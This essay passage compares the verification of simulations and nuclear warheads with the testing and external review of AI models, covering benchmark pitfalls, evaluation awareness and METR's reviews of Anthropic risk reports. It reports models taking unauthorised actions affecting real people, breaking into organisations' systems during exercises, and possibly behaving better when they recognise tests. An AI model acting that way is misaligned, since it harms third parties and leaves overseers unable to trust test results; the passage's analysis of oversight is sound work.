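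A common mistake was to compare speeds at different accuracies. If the simple bar program runs with cells four times as wide, it does 1/64 of the work and has 16 times the error. A network with that larger error might run 50 times faster than the bar program on the fine grid, but the bar program on the coarse grid would be faster still. McGreivy and Hakim therefore require comparisons at equal accuracy or equal running time, and against an efficient standard method. They reran ten of the comparisons with stronger standard methods, and in seven of them the standard method beat the learned one.

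These papers are now a few years old, and the learned weather models have beaten a very strong alternative. But the review is a useful warning that research conclusions from people or AI can be misleading even when every number is correct and repeating the experiment exactly gives the same result.

### Questions that nobody has tested

Engineers can list the conditions in which they have tested a simulation, such as bar temperatures between 80 and 100 degrees. But people can ask a general-purpose AI model about anything, in any words, so its range of uses has no clear limits. It is also hard to say which questions lie between ones it has answered correctly.

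The difficulty of a question is a poor guide to whether an AI model will answer it correctly. A model that can do calculus may still fail at addition, which we would not expect of a person. It may also answer a question correctly but get it wrong when someone rewords it.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) describes a way to measure this. Researchers ask each question in at least five wordings with the same meaning. They call the model's ability *reliable* if the model is always right, *brittle* if it is sometimes right and *absent* if it never is. An ordinary score doesn't separate these cases. If one model is always right on 90 questions out of 100 and always wrong on the other ten, and another has a 90% chance of being right on every question, both score 90%. If the second model's errors are independent from one wording to the next, taking the majority answer across five wordings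 cuts its error rate from 10% to about 1%. The first model's error rate stays at 10%, because it gives the same wrong answer to every wording of the ten questions it gets wrong.

### Models that can recognise a test

A simulation does the same arithmetic whether its input comes from a test or a real design, but an AI model can behave differently when its input contains signs that it is being tested, which developers call *evaluation awareness*. This matters most for *alignment*, which means whether a model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the company's own models, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not.

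Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it doesn't recognise as tests, and never in the ones it does. If it recognises 95% of tests, 1,000 tests should produce about five failures, and the chance of seeing none is under 1%. If it recognises 99.9%, the chance of seeing none is about 90%. A clean record is then very weak evidence that the model behaves well outside tests, and running the same tests ten times as often helps much less than making them harder to recognise.

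This makes the evidence from 2026 hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs by Britain's AI Security Institute. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree over whether the improvement comes from better training or evaluation awareness.

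Models can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic missed one of the four cases in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts.

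One way around the problem is to predict how often a model will show certain behaviours in ordinary use, then count how often it does. *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this by simulating a model's release with about 1.3 million conversations. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so if it predicted ten cases in 100,000 messages, the real number would typically be about seven to 15. This is much closer to forecast verification than an ordinary test is. But the method only works for behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. A service that handles 100 million messages a day could have about 500 cases a day of a behaviour just too rare for the method to predict.

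### Reviewing a warhead and reviewing an AI model

AI companies have begun to publish safety assessments that resemble the yearly assessment of US warheads. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

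The August 2026 report sets out its case as a series of claims, a little like a warhead's list of gates. One is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Another is that, if it had, the company's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that such misalignment has gone unnoticed and the safeguards fail is 0.4% if "very unlikely" means 1%, and 2% if it means 5%. The weapons laboratories were similarly vague when they required margins to exceed uncertainties "significantly", but they could calculate the margins.

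Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". By contrast, a warhead's reviewers include a team from the rival laboratory and a red team that can do its own calculations. Anthropic could also have vetoed the METR review or removed parts of it, though it did neither.

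Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

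The limited abilities of AI models are what the warhead engineers would call margin. A warhead's margin shrinks slowly as its plutonium ages, which gives scientists decades to measure the change, but an AI company can lose much of its margin with one new model. The weapons laboratories can also compare their simulations with about 1,000 past explosions, while nobody has a similar record of catastrophes caused by AI.

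METR's access has since improved. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, but METR could disclose the removal. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

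Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. These are serious weaknesses, although METR has been willing to criticise the company in public. The warhead reviewers aren't fully independent either, since the rival laboratories work for the same government. But a military commander who would have to use the weapons also reports separately to the president, and no official has a comparable role for AI models.

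Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is premature to call such work "verification". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that the companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. She wants reviewers to work more like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outsiders can judge the reviewers too. The weapons laboratories are a poor model for this because they keep most of their evidence secret.
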